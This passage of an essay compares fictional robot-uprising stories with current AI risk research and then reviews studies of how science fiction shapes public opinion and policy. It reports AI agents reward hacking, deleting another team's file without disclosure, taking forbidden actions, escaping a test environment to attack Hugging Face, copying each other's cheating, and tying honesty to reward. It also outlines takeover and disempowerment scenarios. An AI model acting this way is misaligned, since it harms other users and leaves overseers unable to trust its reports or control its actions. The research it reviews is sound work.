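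*Battlestar Galactica* has no such manager, unless God is one, and its wars come close to killing everyone. A slightly more thorough attack on the Colonies, or a disease outbreak in the fleet, could have killed the last survivors. Lee Adama remarks that people's brains outrace their hearts. A flaw like that in human nature might explain why the war keeps returning, but it doesn't explain why a few people always survive.

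Human nature may not be permanent either. Bostrom's posthuman future could remove a cause that no law or treaty could, and Hera's descendants and Banks's genetically altered humans are fictional versions of it. But changing human nature might also remove things that people wanted to save. In "With Folded Hands", surgery removes Sledge's desire to fight, and he stops resisting the humanoids.

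## How well does the pattern match the AI risks that researchers describe?

Bostrom's argument against an endless cycle applies to any collapse, whether or not machines cause it. The rise, war and reset pattern is much more specific. It usually assumes that thinking machines become conscious and resentful, that the conflict is an open war, that people can win or escape, and that the survivors rebuild. Researchers who study AI risk disagree about how likely a disaster is and what it would look like, but each of the best-known recent accounts lacks at least one of these assumptions.

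### Misbehaviour without resentment

Machines in uprising stories usually have a grievance, as the Cylons do about their enslavement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect AI to kill everyone without any such grievance, and to have "weird, strange, alien preferences" rather than a hatred of people.

Asimov's engineers wrote the Three Laws into their robots, whereas real developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on examples. Very different aims can produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution similarly favoured people who liked sweet food because it contained energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost none. If an AI far more capable than people had aims that went astray in a similar way, it might take the land, energy and materials that people need to live, whether or not it was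 conscious. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, explains that the book treats losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, which would not require an unusual mistake.

Critics doubt that trained systems would pursue strange aims so relentlessly, and nobody has built a superintelligence on which to test this. The argument's more modest claim, that training produces behaviour developers don't want, is easier to test and has proved true. A grievance is a poor explanation for such behaviour.

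The security company Gray Swan publishes a record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). It covers one such behaviour, reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. Without any conflict with the other team, it deleted a large file that team was still using, simply to complete its task, and finished without telling anyone.

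OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, while Faisal gives 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise, and Google's two models alone are almost 55 points apart. Cheating, at least, seems to depend heavily on how a developer builds and trains a model, whereas the Catalyst in *Mass Effect* believes that created beings always rebel.

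Britain's AI Security Institute checked five AI models for cheating in cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. All five cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when researchers asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raising concerns about a forbidden action and then taking it.

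In everyday use, such behaviour is mostly a nuisance. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from users. An AI classifier labelled 43 per cent of them as overeagerness. It rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79 per cent of cases and severe in 3.4 per cent.

An incident in July 2026 came much closer to a film plot. Faisal recounts that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The main difference from a film was the motive, since the agents were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

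Bad behaviour can also spread from one machine to another without a shared cause. In *R.U.R.*, the robots print leaflets calling on all robots to kill humanity. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents copied a teammate's cheating. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, 94 per cent of those that saw the cheat accepted went on to cheat themselves. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

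A model that behaves well for the wrong reason is harder to catch than one that cheats, because cheating is visible if someone checks. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task, but it may instead learn to satisfy the grader. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which it has learned.

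Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The conflict between grader and leadership matters because a model that heard only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing and do it out of loyalty.

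They tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

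These versions had no safety training, so the result does not show how often released models would do the same. It does suggest that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes will earn a reward. If so, passing an honesty test is weaker evidence of honesty than developers would like. Højmark and colleagues add that a model might seek the grader's approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Such a model would be closer to the Cylon agents who pass as human in the Colonies, but the researchers' method cannot distinguish it from one that seeks approval for its own sake.

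### Defeat without a battle

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario by a team of forecasters, American and Chinese developers race to build AI that can do AI research. In one of its two endings, the race continues, and the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose official purpose is to keep the peace between the two countries.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes the next part of the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until the remaining humans are in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread quietly through major cities, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.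 By comparison, 50,000 people survive the Cylon attack in *Battlestar Galactica*.

In this scenario, people have lost the conflict by the time they learn of it, so there is no war for anyone to win. Buterin thinks this outcome is much less certain than the scenario suggests, and he asks what would happen if both sides had the powers of advanced AI. The answer depends on whether people can trust the AIs that defend them. In the scenario they can't, because Consensus-1 works for neither country. But if some AIs were reliable, and people had used them in time to build defences against disease, many might survive the attack, and the conflict would look more like the wars in the stories.

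People do better in the other ending. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, recounts how the leading company discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. This is a very small purge, in which a company removes a single system that it made. It works because the company finds the problem while it can still switch the model off.

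### Losing control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could permanently lose control without a surprise attack or a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. They start from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so businesses have to care what people can do and what they want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

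If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. A company that insists on having people make decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need to please its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can spend the money influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the milder version, people remain well off but no longer control much, rather like the humans in Banks's Culture. In the worse version, they can't afford land, energy or food because machines use them more profitably.

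Most of this resembles the professor's argument in *Erewhon*, especially the competition that leaves people little choice. Some of his countrymen hoped to live like well-kept horses, but Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", whom AI has impoverished or pushed aside. He sees early signs of this in strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes, and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He thinks the most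 serious upheaval may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI, as well as from the AI itself.

This is close to the civil war in *Erewhon*, and it makes the purge story look more realistic than the better-known robot uprising. But people who fight back may not succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he reads Kulveit and colleagues as expecting AI-assisted security forces to keep a revolution in check. Much therefore depends on timing, because strikers have power while employers need them, and in this account employers gradually stop needing them.

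In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question the assumption, common to the stories and many of the warnings, that enough intelligence quickly turns into power. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. An AI might invent a drug in a day, but the drug would still need years of clinical trials unless someone reformed the trials. They think AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both wrongly assume that a superintelligence would sweep such obstacles aside.

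In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to a tendency to treat AI as "akin to a separate species", an idea that uprising stories almost always need. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have more time to correct mistakes than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Kapoor and colleagues want to use some of that time to build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and carry on.

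The Hugging Face incident partly supports each side. The agents got past a barrier that their developer had relied on, before any institution had adapted. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later, so ordinary institutions did find out and respond. It is harder to say whether they would do as well against agents that were much better at hiding.

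### Good stories and fictional evidence

Novelists have obvious reasons to prefer a war with the machines. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called the resulting error good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the chance of events that make good stories, because those are the ones they have seen. For example, hardly anyone makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning or replacement, yet Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than heroes fighting off an invasion of robot warriors. He suggested correcting for the bias by taking dull possibilities more seriously and dramatic ones less so.

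Correcting the fictional picture does not mean that AI is safer overall, since some possibilities that would make poor films are worse than the wars in the stories. A gradual loss of control, involving many procurement decisions, would be too slow for a film, and sudden extinction would leave little story to tell.

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a related error in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They knew these were fiction but still started from them, as if they were real past cases. The conversation then turned to how far real AI would differ from a film, though nobody had given a reason to start from the film.

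Yudkowsky also argued that a storyteller cannot express uncertainty as a forecaster can. He imagined a hero boarding an alien spacecraft with a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of carrying an iron crowbar. A writer has to pick one weapon, which the reader then remembers.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes the second part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as "a specific sci-fi story" about how disaster might happen, with a warning that it is only an example. Alexander also helped Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues write *AI 2027*. They describe the scenario's goal as "predictive accuracy", but present it as one of many possible futures. They say that they discarded their draft and started again many times, without aiming at a particular ending, and that much of the result is guesswork.

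Unlike the Skynet story, *AI 2027* is an attempt at an accurate forecast, and readers can check its assumptions about computing power or the speed of research. But extra detail may make a forecast feel more convincing, as it does in a novel, while making the whole sequence less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The final outcome can be more likely than that, because other sequences may lead to it, so finding an implausible step in *AI 2027* does not rule out the danger.

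Fiction can be useful without predicting anything. A story can show that a rule doesn't mean what its makers intended, much as one counterexample can disprove a general claim in mathematics. In "With Folded Hands", the order to guard people from harm leaves "harm" undefined, which would be a flaw even if nobody could ever build a humanoid. In *Star Trek: Picard*, the government bans synthetic beings after an attack that saboteurs staged to bring about the ban. Before passing an emergency law, a real government might ask how it would tell sabotage from a malfunction. Neither story shows how often such failures would happen. A writer can also arrange the plot to produce a failure, so it helps to ask whether it would still occur in a world the writer did not control.

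### Owners, and minds that may matter

*Dune*'s "other men with machines" are easier to find in current accounts of AI risk than its conscious robots. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, where people keep control of AI, a small committee directs the world's most powerful systems. Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocrats have needed some cooperation from the people they rule. An owner with enough obedient machines would need much less cooperation.

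Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that it will turn on its owner, but it can increase the risk that its owner will use it to do harm. A model that never cheated would be a better tool for its owner, whatever the owner wanted. Uprising stories tend to obscure this second risk, because when the robots revolt, the company that built them becomes a victim along with its customers.

Some researchers also share the stories' concern that people could wrong a machine. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will become conscious, or matter morally for other reasons, in the near future. They did not claim that any existing system was conscious. They wanted AI companies to acknowledge the question, assess their systems for signs that they matter morally, and prepare policies. In *Battlestar Galactica*,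 the human colonists take none of these steps before the Cylons revolt.

But the series links two separate questions: whether a machine can suffer and whether it is dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused trouble whether or not they felt anything, and treating them kindly would not obviously have helped, since they were trying to beat a test. A system could also suffer without the means or inclination to fight back. In the stories, people usually learn that they have wronged their machines when the machines attack, but if real machines can be wronged, people may get no such signal.

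### Would the survivors rebuild?

These accounts give the least support to the reset stage. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors, and there are none in the worse ending of *AI 2027*. In gradual disempowerment, people survive and civilisation carries on without collapsing, possibly richer than ever, but people no longer have much say in it.

For other kinds of disaster, research on recovery is fairly encouraging. In a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. Even the last would leave about 800,000 survivors, and she thought it unlikely to lead directly to extinction. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that civilisation would probably recover even if 99 per cent of people died. Unlike the first farmers, survivors would have tools, libraries and crops improved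 over thousands of years of farming.

Getting back to industry could be harder than getting back to farming. The first industrial societies grew on coal that lay near the surface, and people have since burned much of it. Lewis Dartnell, who has written a guide to rebuilding civilisation, suggested in *Out of the Ashes* (2015) that a society might industrialise with charcoal and renewable energy instead, but that it would be very difficult. Nobody can test any of these conclusions properly, because no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

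They also assume that the cause of the disaster goes away. Plagues and nuclear winters end, but a hostile AI could still be there to stop the survivors from planting their first crops. For people to start again, the disaster would have to destroy the machines, or the power stations and factories that keep them running, without killing everyone.

A war between people seems the most likely way for that to happen. Two countries might fight over who controls AI, or over whether anyone should build it, and wreck the industry that AI depends on. Advanced chips would be among the first things to become unavailable, because making them involves suppliers in many countries, and the machines that print the most advanced ones have come from a single Dutch company. AI would then disappear early in the collapse and return late in the recovery. This is a purge story, or an accidental version of one, in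 which machines need not fight humans.

The survivors would probably not forget as thoroughly as the colonists in *Battlestar Galactica*, at least at first, because many printed books would remain and people would tell their children about computers. But most of what researchers know about how AI systems misbehave, including which models cheated and why, exists only in digital form. The drives that hold it fail within decades, so unless people kept copying the records, a physics textbook could easily outlast them.

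## Do these stories change what people believe and do about AI?

Researchers have found that science fiction's effects on what people believe about AI are mostly small or limited to particular groups. Their studies test parts of an assumption commentators often make, that films like The Terminator have made the public afraid of AI. If the assumption is right, public opinion and perhaps some laws rest partly on fiction. Far more people have heard of the Terminator than will ever read records of how AI systems misbehave.

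### Experiments with robots on screen

Autonomous weapons would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and the weapons' supporters accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether this works in a 2018 survey experiment, which they summarised for Good Authority.

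A survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers about them. Half the sample first said which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half did so afterwards. Neither the name nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. When people explained their fears in their own words, they mostly gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

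People who had seen a great deal of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, especially if they had answered the questions about films first. Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions, so being reminded of the films may have affected these viewers' answers. But they did not randomize how many robot films people had seen over the years. The films may have turned viewers against the weapons, or people who already distrusted military technology may have enjoyed the films more. The result also appeared only in a small part of the sample, which makes it more likely to be a fluke.

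In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures of film villains. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, and for most they added a sentence about its benefits, a sentence about its dangers, or both. The sentence about dangers included the possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Most participants also saw one of three sets of pictures: Siri and Alexa; friendly household robots; or Skynet's logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. They then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score for support from 0 to 4.

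The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. The sentences had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 among people who read only about benefits and 2.41 among those who read only about dangers, though neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence. The pictures did matter in combination with the words, but the particular pairing accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when people read about dangers and saw the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, when they read about benefits and saw Siri and Alexa. Those two groups differed in both words and pictures, so the film villains alone do not explain the gap.

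Markus Appel and his co-authors tested a stronger exposure to science fiction than a logo next to a survey question. They showed people either a full-length film with a humanlike robot in a main role or a different film for comparison. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what such robots are, which was associated with a stronger sense that the robots were relevant to them. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. If so, some robot films can make people more comfortable with robots.

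Films can change political opinions on other subjects. DW's *How watching movies can change political views* (2024) reports a study of *Just Mercy* (2019), a drama about a real wrongful conviction. Watching it increased people's empathy for prisoners and their support for reforming American criminal justice. But the film tells a true story about real courts, which gave viewers good reason to learn from it, while viewers of *The Matrix* know that its war is made up.

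All these experiments also share a limitation that could hide a larger effect. They compare people who have just seen a robot with people who have not, but both groups have spent their lives in a culture full of hostile machines, so the experiments measure only the effect of one more exposure. If most of the effect came from the first dozen exposures years ago, the experiments will find very little. Researchers cannot recruit a comparison group of ordinary Americans who have never come across a killer robot.

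### Warnings that are not fiction

More recent experiments have tested factual or realistic warnings, so we can see whether fiction has unusually weak effects. Neuroscience News describes three by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in all. They tested whether news about AI destroying humanity distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions. Headlines about extinction made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more.

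Changing people's concerns did not necessarily change what they wanted governments to do. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told people that AI able to transform the economy might arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made them slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely affected their support for measures such as retraining workers. A picture of Ultron has less effect than these forecasts, which is not surprising because the forecasts concerned people's own jobs.

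The way a writer tells a story can matter, however. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. People were more concerned after reading either version, which could partly be because they had answered the same questions just before reading. That would not explain why the stories about individuals raised concern significantly more than the statistical ones. Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. The *Terminator* films also show a war that kills billions mainly through what it does to one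 person, Sarah Connor.

### What people borrow from films

People can also use a story without believing it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They interviewed half in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

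The interviewees found bad futures easy to imagine. One student described the whole sequence of rise, war and reset, with a civil war between humans and robots and everything in flames, after which people might live in "smaller civilizations". He added that this was probably from a film whose title he did not know. Others just said "Like the Matrix!" and assumed the interviewer would understand.

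The good futures were much less detailed. Students hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, but few could describe a society that differed much from the present one. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap, and attribute it more to a lack of stories than to a lack of hope. They think people find it hard to work towards a future they cannot describe.

Most students did not treat the films as forecasts. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction highly realistic, and only six thought it completely unrealistic. Students usually thought films take a real problem and exaggerate it, and they often placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom and became more optimistic. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI.

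Such films can influence even people who haven't seen them. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of these had brought it up themselves during the interview. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The students knew the interview was about the future of AI and robots, which probably brought films to mind, and 60 Hungarian students cannot represent the public. Still, the interviews help explain the experiments. Asking people only whether they support AI would miss a film's influence on what they can imagine.

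Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report on focus groups by the consultancy Engagious, contains a possible example. In the first round, participants heard about catastrophic risks in a script that mentioned Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and many thought the risks implausible. For the second round, Engagious replaced those references with a plain account of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Most participants had not heard of the attack. Many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks seemed less far-fetched to them.

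Engagious removed three famous businessmen at the same time as it added the attack, so this was not a controlled experiment, and some listeners may have distrusted the businessmen. But the result fits the view that people already knew the story and were waiting for a reason to believe it.

### What polls can show

In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI could one day destroy humanity. Other surveys give lower figures because their questions differ. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would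 end the human race. A person could reasonably think that AI *could* destroy humanity, that it is unlikely to, and that the possibility is still worrying.

Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Some may have been thinking of a distant future, as the Budapest students were. Others may have agreed with an alarming survey statement without having thought much about it.

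None of these polls can show that films caused the fear. That would require knowing what the same people would have believed if they had never encountered the films, and a poll records only what they believe now. By 2026 Americans had also heard warnings from scientists and the heads of AI companies, used chatbots, and read news about AI and jobs. Asking which films people have seen would help a little, but anxious people may choose frightening films, and people who avoid the films still pick up their plots. Even respondents who mention *The Terminator* may be using it to explain a fear that came from elsewhere.

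Differences between age groups also suggest that other things affect concern about AI more than films do. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, found that 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 were concerned about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 or older. Vicsek and Pinter think young people have probably come across more dystopian stories than older people have. If such stories were the main cause of concern, one would expect young people to be more worried. The poll cannot rule out an effect of films, however, because age also affects how people use AI, where they get their news and what they have to lose.

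### *WarGames* and the president

A film can have an effect by reaching someone with power, even if it does not persuade the whole public. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for unreleased games dials into a military computer by mistake. The armed forces have given it control of America's nuclear missiles because human officers might hesitate to launch them. The teenager starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and the computer, which cannot tell a game from a war, tries to win. It stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner.

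The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber warfare. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, he described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey looked into it and came back a week later. "Mr. President," he said, "the problem is much worse than you think." In September 1984, after fifteen months of work by officials, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

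This is the best documented case of a film about a dangerous computer influencing policy, because each step from the screening to the directive has a date and named participants. The directive might still have been issued without the film, since specialists had warned about such break-ins since the 1960s and some officials were keen to act. One of those specialists, Willis Ware, had told the film's writers that a break-in like David's was possible because an officer who wanted to work from home might leave a connection open.

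Through the film, a real expert's warning reached a president who had not heard it from his own staff. Reagan sensibly asked someone who could find out whether the threat was real, and the directive was based on the answer. It dealt with people breaking into computers, the realistic half of the plot, and left aside the machine that nearly starts a war. But it also gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a leading role in protecting civilian government computers. Many in Congress objected, and a 1987 law gave most of that work to a civilian agency.

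A more recent case is weaker evidence. Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film. But Biden's officials had already been working on AI policy for some time, and Reed did not say that the film changed the order.

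### "Butlerian Jihad" as a slogan

*Dune* has given politics a phrase, the "Butlerian Jihad". For people who know the novels, it is shorthand for a total ban on thinking machines, though it also evokes a holy war. Elon Musk mentioned it in a 2014 post, the same year he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and novelist, turned Herbert's Butlerian Jihad into a serious proposal in his 2021 essay "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". He suggested banning AI research on the same kind of moral grounds as the creation of human-animal hybrids, which most people would oppose without first estimating how many deaths the hybrids might cause. This is a fair use of Herbert, whose commandment also works as a taboo. A taboo has the advantage that it does not depend on a forecast that may turn out wrong, but this also makes it difficult to revise, as the long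 life of Herbert's ban suggests.

Michael Cuenco went further in the title of his 2023 essay for the magazine *Compact*, "We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I." Readers of *Dune* could tell from the reference that he wanted more than cautious regulation, and even readers who missed it could tell that he was very angry.

Some people who share some of the worry criticize the slogan. James Poulos, a conservative writer on technology, objects to a Butlerian Jihad and has argued that citizens should have a right to own and control powerful computers, much as Frank Herbert did in his guide to home computers. This approach works better for computers that people can understand and direct than for a system that might act against its owner.

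James Pethokoukis, who writes about economics and technology at the American Enterprise Institute, stated his objection in a title in October 2026: "Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'". In Asimov's *Foundation* (1951), a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a colony of scholars to preserve knowledge, so that the dark age will last one thousand years instead of thirty thousand. This attitude to technology is far more hopeful than smashing the machines, but it is an awkward model for AI policy because Asimov's robot Daneel turns out to be secretly guiding the galaxy. Choosing between the novels does not settle how much risk to accept from a real system.

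### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" online.

*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) cites court documents showing that the suspect had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors allege that he also went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards that he wanted to burn it down and kill everyone inside. They say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives.

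His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best" and says he was having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Courthouse News reported that she told the court he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report.

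Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. In June, police were trying to identify a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports from the July hearing that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of a trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing this for the time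 being, and that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, condemned the attack, as did others who want to restrict the technology. They had practical as well as moral reasons. Violence makes it easy to dismiss everyone who warns about extinction as a fanatic, and it would do very little to stop AI, because companies would replace their executives and rivals would carry on.

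The username shows that the accused man knew *Dune*, or at least the slogan, but not that the novel led him to do anything. His writings were about extinction, which he could have read about in many works of non-fiction, whereas the Jihad in Herbert's novels is mainly about people giving up their judgement to machines. Someone who already wants to fight AI may choose the name because it suits him. If his lawyers are right about his illness, his reading explains even less.

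Some evidence suggests that fiction can make political violence seem more acceptable. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris report three experiments on dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government. The stories made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, could be justified. They did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it.

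Those experiments measured opinions shortly after people read or watched a story. Most people would agree that violence is sometimes justified after a lesson on the Second World War, and agreeing with that is very far from attacking someone's house. The stories were also about human tyrants. The results might help explain how readers respond to a rebellion against "other men with machines", but *Dune* is an odd book to draw encouragement from, since its hero dreads the holy war he starts.

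### What people actually propose

Hardly any proposal from governments, campaigners or companies in 2026 resembles the Butlerian Jihad in *Dune*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward that year, comes closest because it would ban one kind of machine, superintelligence, outright. But nobody has built superintelligence, so the ban would leave people with the machines they depend on, unlike the purges in *Erewhon* and *Dune*.

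As with the purge in *Erewhon*, if the ban on superintelligence succeeds, nobody will find out whether it was necessary, and the people who lose most from it will say it was not. Unlike the purge, though, the ban would deprive people only of benefits they have never had. Those benefits might be enormous, and they are the strongest reason to hesitate. Like the bans in the stories, it would need other countries to cooperate.

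*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, addresses that international problem. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The tools would let people slow AI development when they decide they should. No one in a purge story is like the signatories, who would be machinists in Butler's civil war but want better ways to slow it down.

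Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed more detailed rules for the leading AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

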